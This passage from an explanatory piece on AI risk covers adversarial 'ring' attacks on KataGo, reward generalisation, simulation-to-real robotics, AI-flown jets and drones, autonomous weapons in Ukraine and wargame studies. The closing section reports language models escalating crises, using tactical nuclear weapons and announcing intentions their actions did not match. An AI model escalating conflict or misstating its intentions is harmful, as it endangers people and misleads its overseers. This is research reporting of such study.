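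*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions and tried two others. One was an arms race, in which the defender and the attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's type builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that it might be judging rings too locally.

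| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style defender's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | A new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | The last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
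| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder to train, and some attacks stopped working when the defender searched further ahead. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that another attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 simulations and 27% at 65,536. But no defence held against every new attacker, and most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. Human players find all these variations about equally easy to handle. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer also classed the attacks on the arms-race defender and the transformer as ring attacks.

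The problem also occurs outside Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar test in the fighting game Street Fighter, where a program trained to exploit its opponents eventually beat agents from every training method more than half the time. League training, the approach behind AlphaStar, was one of these methods, though it made agents harder to exploit than practice without a learning opponent did.

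### Why the skill stopped where practice stopped

Reinforcement learning makes an agent better at whatever earns reward in the situations it meets. Roughly speaking, it raises this total:

average reward = sum over all situations of (share of practice × reward earned there)

If a situation never comes up in training, how badly the agent would handle it has no effect on its total reward. If two habits earn the same reward throughout training, training does not favor the one the designers intended.

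The moved coin shows how this works. Reaching the coin is worth 10 points. When every coin is at the right-hand end, an agent that always runs right and one that seeks the coin both average 10, assuming they survive every level. Now suppose 2% of the coins are elsewhere and the agent that runs right bumps into 55% of those, the baseline agent's rate in the replication. Its average falls to 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91. Seeking the coin scores less than 1% more, but over millions of attempts that is enough to change what the agent learns.

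Self-play gives a program more variety than a fixed game does, but only the variety the program itself produces. A copy of KataGo that had never discovered the ring attack could not exploit KataGo's misjudgment of rings. Tseng and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation for the weakness, now that a different type of network has failed in the same way, but they have not proved it.

### Evidence of wider skill

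Other researchers were meanwhile making game-playing programs more general. DeepMind's MuZero, described in *Nature* in December 2020, searched ahead using a model it had learned, whereas AlphaZero's search needed the rules of the game. For a sequence of imagined moves, the model predicted the rewards, the good next moves and the likely winner. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games.

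MuZero planned without being given a game's exact rules, which had been one of the advantages that games gave machines. The same learning method worked across different games, but MuZero still needed a separate network for each one and millions of real games to learn from.

DeepMind's XLand project (2021) aimed to build a single agent that could do many things. XLand is a simulated three-dimensional playground whose software generates landscapes, objects, goals and other players. Agents practised about 700,000 different games there, then were tested on games the team had kept out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve. That is a low bar, but the same network was playing games it had never practised, which neither AlphaZero nor DQN could do.

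A follow-up in 2023 added hidden rules, such as which two objects combine to make a third. The agent had several attempts at each new task and improved by remembering earlier ones, with no change to its weights. DeepMind reported that it adapted about as quickly as people did. This result is the strongest evidence against the view that agents trained in games can only repeat what they have practised. But all the tasks took place in one simulated world, with the same physics and the same few kinds of action and goal.

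DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in April 2025, was general in the same sense as MuZero, but over a wider range. It learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside that model. Researchers normally have to adjust a learning program's settings for each new kind of problem, but DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to the control of simulated robots. In the building game Minecraft, it became the first program to obtain a diamond from scratch without learning from human play. Obtaining a diamond takes a long chain of steps, and the program received a reward for each of 12 milestones. Like MuZero, DreamerV3 started afresh on each task, so an agent that had learned to find diamonds could not play Pong.

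### What the tests say about breadth

KataGo lacked breadth, the first of the five conditions for a Terminator scenario, even within Go, because an unfamiliar kind of opponent could beat it on a familiar board. None of the programs in these experiments carried a skill from a game to an unrelated task. A championship score is therefore poor evidence of what a program will do outside its training conditions, and it cannot justify general alarm about machines.

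CoinRun agents coped with new levels after enough varied practice, and XLand agents coped with new games, so the results don't show that learning programs must stay narrow. But this required a simulator that could produce thousands or millions of varied situations, which is much easier to build for a playground than for a battlefield. A program with blind spots can also be dangerous, because it may work well until a person or an accident exposes one.

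All these agents learned by acting in games. Later agents were built on large language models, which are first trained on a vast amount of human writing about almost every subject, so a CoinRun player's failures don't reliably predict theirs. Researchers have had to test these agents separately, sometimes on unfamiliar games such as those in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

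## From simulators to aircraft, drones and robots, 2018 to 2026

The Go, Atari and CoinRun programs all acted inside software that responded to every move exactly as it had in training. The same command to a robot can have different results, because motors lag, parts wear out and objects slip. Around 2018, researchers began to carry game-style training over to real machines. This work bears on physical reach, the second of the five conditions for a Terminator scenario.

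### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

OpenAI worked on this problem with a five-fingered robot hand, which it trained first to turn a block and then to solve a Rubik's Cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes training equivalent to roughly 13,000 years of practice, all in a simulator. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn and in what order, while the neural network controlled the fingers to make each turn and keep the cube in the hand.

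The simulator was wrong in many small ways. When the team sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, the joints ended up in visibly different positions. In the real fingers, as in human ones, the middle segment bends before the tip, but the first simulator moved both by about the same amount. The cube was even harder to simulate. Its 26 pieces rub against each other, flex slightly and snap into line, and some brands do this much more readily than others.

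Errors like these matter because reinforcement learning rewards whatever works in the simulator. A grip that holds the cube only at the simulator's exact friction earns full reward in training but drops the real cube.

OpenAI addressed this with domain randomisation, which changes the simulator's physics at random during training. Gravity eventually varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is about 9.8), the cube's width between 4.9 and 6.6 centimetres and its mass between 36 and 158 grams. The team also varied friction, delays and errors in the sensor readings. A grip that depends on one exact set of values then earns little reward on average, so training favours grips that work under varied conditions. If the ranges are wide enough, they may include the conditions of the real world.

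Very wide ranges make learning slow, so the software started with a single setting based on measurements of the real hand and gradually widened the ranges. For example, if gravity currently varies between 9 and 11, the software tests the network with gravity fixed at 11. It raises the upper limit a little if the network does well and lowers it if the network does badly.

The network also had a memory, which let it adjust to the particular cube it was holding. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at around four seconds.

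The clearest evidence that randomisation helped comes from the separate network that located the cube in camera images. Without varied training images, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With varied images, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

The team then tested each version of the system on the real hand, giving it ten attempts at a fixed sequence of 43 actions (26 quarter-turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube). The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one.

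| Training | How the system tracked the cube's faces | Average actions completed | Half the sequence | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Ranges widened automatically, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Widened automatically, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Widened further, months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
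| The same network | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best version completed the full sequence twice in ten attempts, and only with a cube that transmitted its state by Bluetooth. The sequence was harder than most, because almost any scrambled cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter-turns. The network also kept going, at least for several moves, when researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together or prodded the cube with a toy giraffe, none of which had been part of its training.

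Smaller changes could still worsen performance. OpenAI's earlier block-turning network had averaged 18.8 successes in a row, but the same network averaged four after the team altered the hand and the simulator.

### Dogfights in software and in the air

DARPA chose the dogfight as a first step towards AI pilots for the US military. A dogfight is a close-range fight in which each pilot tries to point their aircraft's nose at the other aircraft. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters, and the programs went undefeated against a military aviator, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

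The runner-up in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials is the best-documented entry. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program beat a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0. The program had three networks trained for different parts of a fight and a fourth that chose among them.

No simulated shots were involved. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away:

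damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

At 500 feet the rate was 1, and at 1,750 feet it was 0.5. A pilot could also lose by dropping below 1,000 feet, and the fight was a draw if neither pilot had lost after 300 seconds. A beginner might never get its opponent into the cone and so never earn a reward, so Pope's team added smaller rewards based on expert knowledge, much as OpenAI had done for Dota 2.

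The program had a large advantage in information. It could use the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation fifty times a second, without sensor errors, while a pilot in a real cockpit has to keep the other aircraft in sight during hard turns. The 5–0 score shows that the program controlled a simulated aircraft superbly under these rules, but it is much weaker evidence of how the program would perform in real air combat.

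DARPA moved on to real flight in December 2022 with the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software could fly. The early flights used simulated opponents and weapons. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, said they had brought no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results" (DARPA, 2023). The engineers responded by changing the software overnight and flying again the next morning. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that they changed more than 100,000 lines of it over 21 test flights.

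In September 2023 an AI flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) called the flights the first such tests in the air. Two safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. The team had also written safety rules into the AI, and DARPA said in a video that the AI never broke human pilots' norms for safe flight (Breaking Defense, 2024).

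The flights are good evidence that software trained largely in simulation can fly a fighter through violent manoeuvres without an accident, although nearly everything public about them comes from the organisations that ran them. DARPA did not announce who won, so the flights don't show whether the AI fought better than a person. Hefron said the programme was "not primarily about dogfighting". Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that its managers wanted to find out whether pilots could trust such software, and that they expected the lessons to help with uncrewed aircraft that accompany crewed fighters on strikes and reconnaissance.

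### Racing drones

In drone racing, pilots steer a drone through a series of gates while wearing a headset that shows the view from its camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes an autonomous racer called Swift and its races against three human champions. Each lap was 75 metres long with seven gates, and the first drone to finish three laps won. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion.

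| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, twice winner of an international open World Cup | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three times Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift also flew the fastest race, by half a second. Of its ten defeats, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two happened because it was slower.

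Swift learned in a simulator that rewarded it for getting closer to the next gate and keeping that gate in the camera's view. Kaufmann's team then corrected the simulator instead of relying on random variation alone. They flew the drone around the real track while outside cameras measured its exact position. They compared these measurements with the drone's own estimates and the simulator's predictions, built the typical errors into the simulator, and trained the network further.

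The method worked well, but it limited Swift to a track that the team had already mapped and flown. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a change in lighting could make the system fail, and they had not trained it to recover after a crash, which human pilots can often do. Swift also flew for the best expected time regardless of its opponent, whereas a person with a comfortable lead can slow down to avoid accidents.

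The comparison wasn't entirely even in other respects. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, against 220 for an expert pilot, and had a motion sensor that gave it something like a sense of balance. But the human pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often.

A later competition removed some of these advantages. In April 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology won an autonomous racing championship in Abu Dhabi against 13 other AI teams, then beat human pilots in a knockout tournament. Its drone reached 95.8 km/h, according to Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*. MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First* reports that the beaten pilots included three former champions of the Drone Champions League, and that the organisers supplied the drones, which had a single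 forward-facing camera. The teams still had maps of the track and training data beforehand, according to MRS's *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*.

A human won the next contest, in January 2026, when the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim narrowly beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute in a best-of-nine final. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), the institute's own report, describes Kim as waiting for the drone to make a mistake, which it eventually did. The institute's drone had been the fastest autonomous entrant, with a lap of 12.032 seconds against 12.832 for Delft's, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* (2026). On a known track, the best autonomous drones and the best human pilots are now close enough that either can win.

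### Table tennis

Table tennis adds an opponent who tries to make every shot hard to return. Ace, a robot arm built by Sony, uses nine cameras placed around the court, according to Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026). In April 2025 it played five elite amateurs and two professionals, with licensed umpires. Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* reports that the amateurs had trained for more than ten years and practised about 20 hours a week. Ace beat three of the amateurs but lost to both professionals, winning only one game against them.

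It has improved a good deal since. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives results from best-of-three matches between February and April 2026 against eight players who were or had recently been ranked professionals.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (woman) | 195 | 100% | No |
| Shiomi (woman), February | 32 | 75% | No |
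| Ono (man) | 296 | 0% | No |
| Shiomi, March | 32 | 100% | No |
| Okano (man) | 179 | 100% | No |
| Kihara (woman) | 13 | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 99 | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi (man) | 211 | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano (woman) | 5 | 100% | Yes |

The most convincing wins were over Miyuu Kihara, then ranked 26th among women, and Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, because outside umpires officiated those matches. Hirano thought Ace could reach the top ten among women but would be around 50th among men, because men with stronger serves or more power could break through its defence. The results in the table fit her view, since the only players who won at least half of their matches against Ace were men.

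Sony AI says the matches followed official competition rules. These must have been the rules of a particular competition, because some games ended 11–10 and standard international rules require a two-point lead to win.

Sony improved Ace partly by retraining it on shots from its earlier matches. The company also used match data to correct the simulator's models of how the ball flies and bounces, an approach similar to Swift's. Engineers fitted stronger motors and removed over 4 kilograms from the robot. Ace still couldn't produce as much spin as the professionals.

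Ace probably benefited from playing opponents who had never faced it before these sessions. Professional athletes study their rivals, and people exploited weaknesses in both KataGo and OpenAI's 2017 Dota 2 bot once someone had found them. Shiomi returned three weeks after her first session and lost every match, but one player's results are not enough to show whether practice against Ace helps opponents.

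### Why contests suit machines better than kitchens

These machines succeeded in short contests with a clear result. A simulated dogfight lasted at most five minutes, and a drone race covered 225 metres. The designers knew the equipment, the playing area and the rules, and could simulate them well enough for practice. Engineers were also there to fix problems between attempts.

The physics also helped. A drone in the air and a ball in flight follow equations that engineers know well, and a racket touches a ball for only an instant. The robot hand was in contact with its cube almost all the time, and it had by far the worst results, even after 13,000 simulated years of practice. Household work involves a lot of this prolonged contact, often with soft objects such as laundry or food. It also has no fixed playing area, because every home has different cupboards and people leave things in different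 places.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the general pattern in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Evolution explains this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people hardly notice using them. Abstract reasoning feels harder because it evolved more recently.

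The paradox also has a practical side. Nobody can write down exactly how to pick up a coin, so programmers had no rules to copy. Learning from examples gets around this, but it requires data. People have recorded millions of chess games and written vast amounts of text, while hardly anyone has recorded the forces on their fingertips as they fold a shirt.

Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who warned about inferring competence from performance, argues in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous, despite the hundreds of millions, perhaps billions, of dollars investors are spending to train them. The missing sense of touch is central to his case. Many companies train robots on videos of people doing tasks, which show where the fingers go but not how hard they press or when an object begins to slip. The palm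 side of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that supply this information.

OpenAI's hand gives some support to each side of this argument. Its network received the positions of the fingertips and the cube but no touch readings, and it still turned the cube's faces and recovered from some slips. So a robot can do a difficult manual task without a sense of touch. But the hand worked inside a cage of cameras and motion trackers, handled one object, and usually failed before finishing. Brooks's forecast also concerns present robots and training methods, so better touch sensors, and recordings made with them, could overturn it.

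Brooks predicts that in fifteen years there will be plenty of robots that people call humanoid, though he thinks they will look like neither people nor today's humanoids. He called the idea of machines that could do any household job "pure fantasy thinking", Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in February. Brooks co-founded iRobot, known for the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, and his view is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement of what the newest robots can do.

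Company videos can't establish how capable a robot is. A robot that folds a towel on film may have practised with that towel on that table, and the company may have shown only its best attempt. A person may also be operating the robot remotely. This is a legitimate way to collect training data or help a robot that is stuck, but the video then partly shows the operator's skill. A fair test would put the robot in rooms it had never been in, count every attempt and record each time a person intervened.

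Walking adds the risk of falling, which is more dangerous with larger robots. A robot twice as tall as another with the same proportions weighs about eight times as much, so a fall that would only scuff a small robot can injure someone standing beside a large one. Brooks considers the safety of people near walking humanoids an unsolved problem.

Better training in a simulator can't fix hardware faults, such as the limited battery life and vulnerability to moisture of the two Phantom humanoids sent to Ukraine.

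### What an army of machines would need

Even if engineers solved dexterity tomorrow, an army of robots would still need a source of electricity and spare parts. As a rough calculation with made-up figures, 10,000 robots that each used 500 watts for 16 hours a day would need 80 megawatt-hours of electricity daily, delivered to wherever they were fighting. If each robot broke down once in every 100 hours of work, they would need 1,600 repairs a day.

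Robots need frequent maintenance even in laboratories, where conditions are much gentler than on a battlefield. The tendons kept failing in the robot hand that OpenAI used to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, so the team had to redesign parts of it. The changes made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long, but people had to diagnose the problem, make new parts and fit them.

Most of the people who supply a robot's parts and power would be far from the fighting. Motors need copper and magnets, batteries need refined lithium or other materials, and control computers need chips. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which buys parts from many suppliers. People run the mines, power stations, ports and factories in this chain, and a machine at war with humanity would have to replace them or keep them working.

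Copying software costs almost nothing, but every robot has to be built. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks thinks that machines able to lift what people lift might shrink to a quarter of their present size at best, and so perhaps to a quarter of their price. The price of computing has fallen far more than that. Brooks's limit may be too strict, because mass production can make a product cheaper without making it smaller. The price of lithium-ion battery packs, for example, fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. But the cheap batteries came from enormous factories that took years to build and that anyone watching would have noticed.

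The machines' dependence on industry is therefore a strong obstacle to the long war between people and machines in the films. This obstacle would weaken if robots took over mining, manufacturing and repair, but that would require the general dexterity they lack. It also protects people less when other people willingly supply the machines, as governments at war do with their drones. It offers almost no protection against a short attack with existing weapons, such as Skynet's nuclear strike.

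## Weapons that choose their own targets, 2017 to 2026

Russia and Ukraine each build millions of drones, and a small number now carry software that chooses what to hit. These are the most literal killer robots so far, and they needed no general intelligence. Their makers combined cameras, cheap computer chips and software that recognises objects in pictures.

### Early warnings

The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons described such machines fairly accurately. Its example was armed quadcopters that could search for and kill people who met set criteria, and it predicted them within years rather than decades. Its main concern was their low price, since autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need materials that are costly and hard to get. It warned that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

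Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute turned the warning into a short film, *Slaughterbots*, which campaigners showed at a UN meeting in Geneva in November 2017. In the film, a company executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a person's face and kills them. Unknown attackers then release swarms of the drones against politicians and students. The drones never rebel, and people decide who should die.

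Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied in *IEEE Spectrum* that the film's separate technologies existed but its scenario was far-fetched. He doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones to attack civilians, and expected defenders to find ways to stop them, some as simple as nets. Russell and three colleagues doubted that such defences would protect a population from a mass attack. The war in Ukraine partly supports both sides. Soldiers now hang nets over roads near the front, but small drones, most of them flown by people, still cause a large share of the casualties.

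The first well-known report of real use concerned Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating soldiers there the year before and could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say that the drones had chosen their own targets in that attack or had killed anyone, though some headlines announced the first killing by an autonomous robot. The manufacturer said that an operator had to select the target.

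A more specific claim appeared in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian drone maker said that a battlefield test two years earlier had killed two Russian soldiers. Ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The claim rests on the manufacturer's word and concerns a single test.

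### Degrees of autonomy

Whether the Libyan drones were autonomous depends on who or what picked their targets. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) restates the Red Cross definition, under which an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets "without human intervention".

The US military's policy, Directive 3000.09, defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words. It distinguishes them from semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive's definition also includes autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

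| Degree of autonomy | Who or what selects the target | What a person can do after activation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A person | Steer the weapon until it hits | A drone flown by a pilot wearing a video headset |
| Semi-autonomous | A person | Often nothing, if the radio link fails | A drone that follows a vehicle its operator has marked |
| Autonomous, supervised | Software | Override it, if there is time | An air-defence system in automatic mode |
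| Autonomous, unsupervised | Software | Nothing | A drone that searches for targets without a radio link |

Directive 3000.09 does not ban any of these. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and an extra review by senior officials for most new autonomous weapons. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

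Autonomy in movement is separate from autonomy in targeting. An AI flew the X-62A through dogfights without any real weapons, while a landmine cannot move but detonates without a person choosing the victim. In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered production of two designs of uncrewed jet that will fly alongside crewed fighters. It calls the first design semi-autonomous. In October an F-22 pilot gave one of these jets general tactical instructions, and the jet's software determined how to carry them out.

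### Software that holds a target

In Ukraine, both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many drones lose contact with their pilots before they reach a target. Drone makers responded with software for the last seconds of the flight. An operator finds and marks a target on the screen, and the software follows it in the camera image and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. The drone counts as semi-autonomous because a person has chosen the target.

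The NZ Herald published a reporter's account of a demonstration in which a drone from the Ukrainian company Vyriy chased the company's chief executive, Oleksii Babenko, as he rode away on a motorcycle. He could not outrun it, and his colleagues had to switch off the tracking.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated the benefit in a study of March 2025, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Drones under manual control hit their targets 10 to 20% of the time, she reported, and autonomous guidance raised this to around 70 to 80%. The average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the hit rate. An attacker who wants a 90% chance of at least one hit needs more, because an unlucky run of misses is always possible. If p is the hit rate and n the number of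 drones, then:

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Guidance | Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 10% | 10 | 22 |
| Manual | 20% | 5 | 11 |
| Autonomous at the end | 70% | 1.4 | 2 |
| Autonomous at the end | 80% | 1.25 | 2 |

In Bondar's summary, one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. The figures are estimates rather than results of a controlled trial, and the formula assumes that each drone succeeds or fails independently. But one powerful jammer can bring down a whole batch of manually flown drones, so the last column probably makes them look more effective than they are.

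The software is also cheap. According to Hindustan Times, the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law claims that its add-on module costs from $150, raises the price of a drone by 10 to 20% and multiplies the hit rate by two to five. The company has a commercial interest in these figures, but even the least favourable ones imply a 40% lower cost per hit (1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6).

In the same study, Bondar found that full autonomy was still absent from Ukraine's battlefield in March 2025. A single test near Bakhmut would hardly have changed her assessment. Use of semi-autonomous weapons has grown quickly since then. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January, and that a person still decided when to use the guidance.

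### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones, shaped like model aeroplanes, flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia in south-eastern Ukraine. One dived towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line but crashed into a block of flats, where its explosion hit people who had taken shelter. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital, Hindustan Times reports. Two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries.

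Kramer reported in the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (24 August 2026) that no pilot had been flying the drone. Human operators had programmed it to go to a particular petrol station. On the way, its software compared the view from its camera with stored pictures of the terrain to stay on course. Close to the station, it chose the exact point to hit, most likely the propane tanks, because its makers had trained it to recognise them. Nobody approved the choice or could have cancelled it.

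Investigators had several reasons for believing this. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), none of the group was transmitting radio signals. A missing antenna alone would prove little because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone can also fly a fixed route to fixed coordinates. The better evidence was a small Nvidia computer that the Russians had not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the code and see which objects the drone was meant to attack. The computer is a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia sells it to students and start-ups, and resellers supply it to countries where Nvidia does not.

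Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. Times reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But as Meduza notes, the Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Russia was very likely testing such drones in the city, but it is somewhat less certain that this one was guided as the officials described.

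Experts also differ on how autonomous the drone was. Bondar told Kramer that the attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. She has also written that this kind of Russian technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) went much further than Bondar, relaying a belief that these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop", although Russian landmines had been killing people that way for years.

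Part of the disagreement comes from the word "target". If the target was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software only decided where to strike it, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the US definition. The drone was autonomous if the target was a propane tank, because the software selected that. Hindustan Times reports instead that operators sent the drone to an area without designating any target, which would make it plainly autonomous.

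Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer, "In a few years, we will be living in a 'Terminator' movie." The drone met two of the five conditions for a Terminator scenario, physical reach and access to force, and its lack of a radio link made it hard to stop. But it could recognise only a few kinds of object. It was attacking the kind of place its operators had sent it to attack, and there is no sign that it had a purpose of its own.

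Ukraine has tested similar weapons. According to *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, an article by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea without killing any civilians. This claim also comes from only one side, and outsiders can't easily check it.

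Some experts argue that armies should eventually be required to use such weapons, because a drone with a camera can check what it is about to hit, unlike an artillery shell. Opponents reply that software may fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers. The Zaporizhzhia deaths do not settle the question, because people had aimed the drone at a civilian petrol station, and it missed and killed three bystanders.

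A recognition system can be accurate and still pick mostly wrong targets if there are few right ones. Suppose, with made-up figures, that software recognises 95% of military trucks and mistakes only 1% of civilian vehicles for them. In an area with 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would flag on average about 9.5 of the trucks and 10 of the civilian vehicles, so more than half its targets would be civilian. Near a front line where almost every vehicle is military, the same software would make hardly any such mistakes, so its safety depends heavily on where people send it.

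### Language models in simulated crises

Self-targeting drones decide where to strike, but not whether to start a war. Armed forces have also become interested in large language models, which can summarise intelligence and suggest plans. Hindustan Times reports that the Pentagon pressed AI companies in 2026 to allow all lawful uses of their models, and that Anthropic refused to allow two, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how the models would act.

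*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation with eight countries, all controlled by copies of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from negotiation to a full nuclear attack, and another model then described the consequences. For each of five models, the team ran ten simulations that began with an invasion, ten that began with a cyberattack and ten that began peacefully.

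The researchers scored each action for escalation. Posturing added 4 points, a violent attack 28 and a nuclear attack 60, while a conciliatory action subtracted 2. All five models escalated at least some of the time, often suddenly, and they tended to start arms races even when nobody had attacked. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 over the two weeks. Nuclear strikes were rare, but one model once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." It was the most erratic model, a raw version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions safely.

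Newer models were no more peaceful. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published *AI Arms and Influence* in February 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 matches against one another as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

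At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 matches. Full-scale nuclear attacks on the other country were rare. No model ever surrendered or made a real concession, although the list of actions included both. At most, they reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in matches with no announced end but escalated sharply when a deadline approached.

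The deadline result recalls Wiener's fear of a machine that learns from war games and wins "a nominal victory on points". A match with a last turn and a winner gives a player a reason to gamble at the end, and the model faced none of the consequences of a real war. The main objection to both studies is likewise that a simulation differs from real command. The researchers wrote the list of actions, the background story and the rules for winning, and different choices might have produced less violence. The models may also have been imitating the thrillers and strategy books in their training data, in which a crisis that ends quietly makes a poor story. Real leaders have advisers, allies and time to reconsider, and they expect to face the consequences of their decisions.

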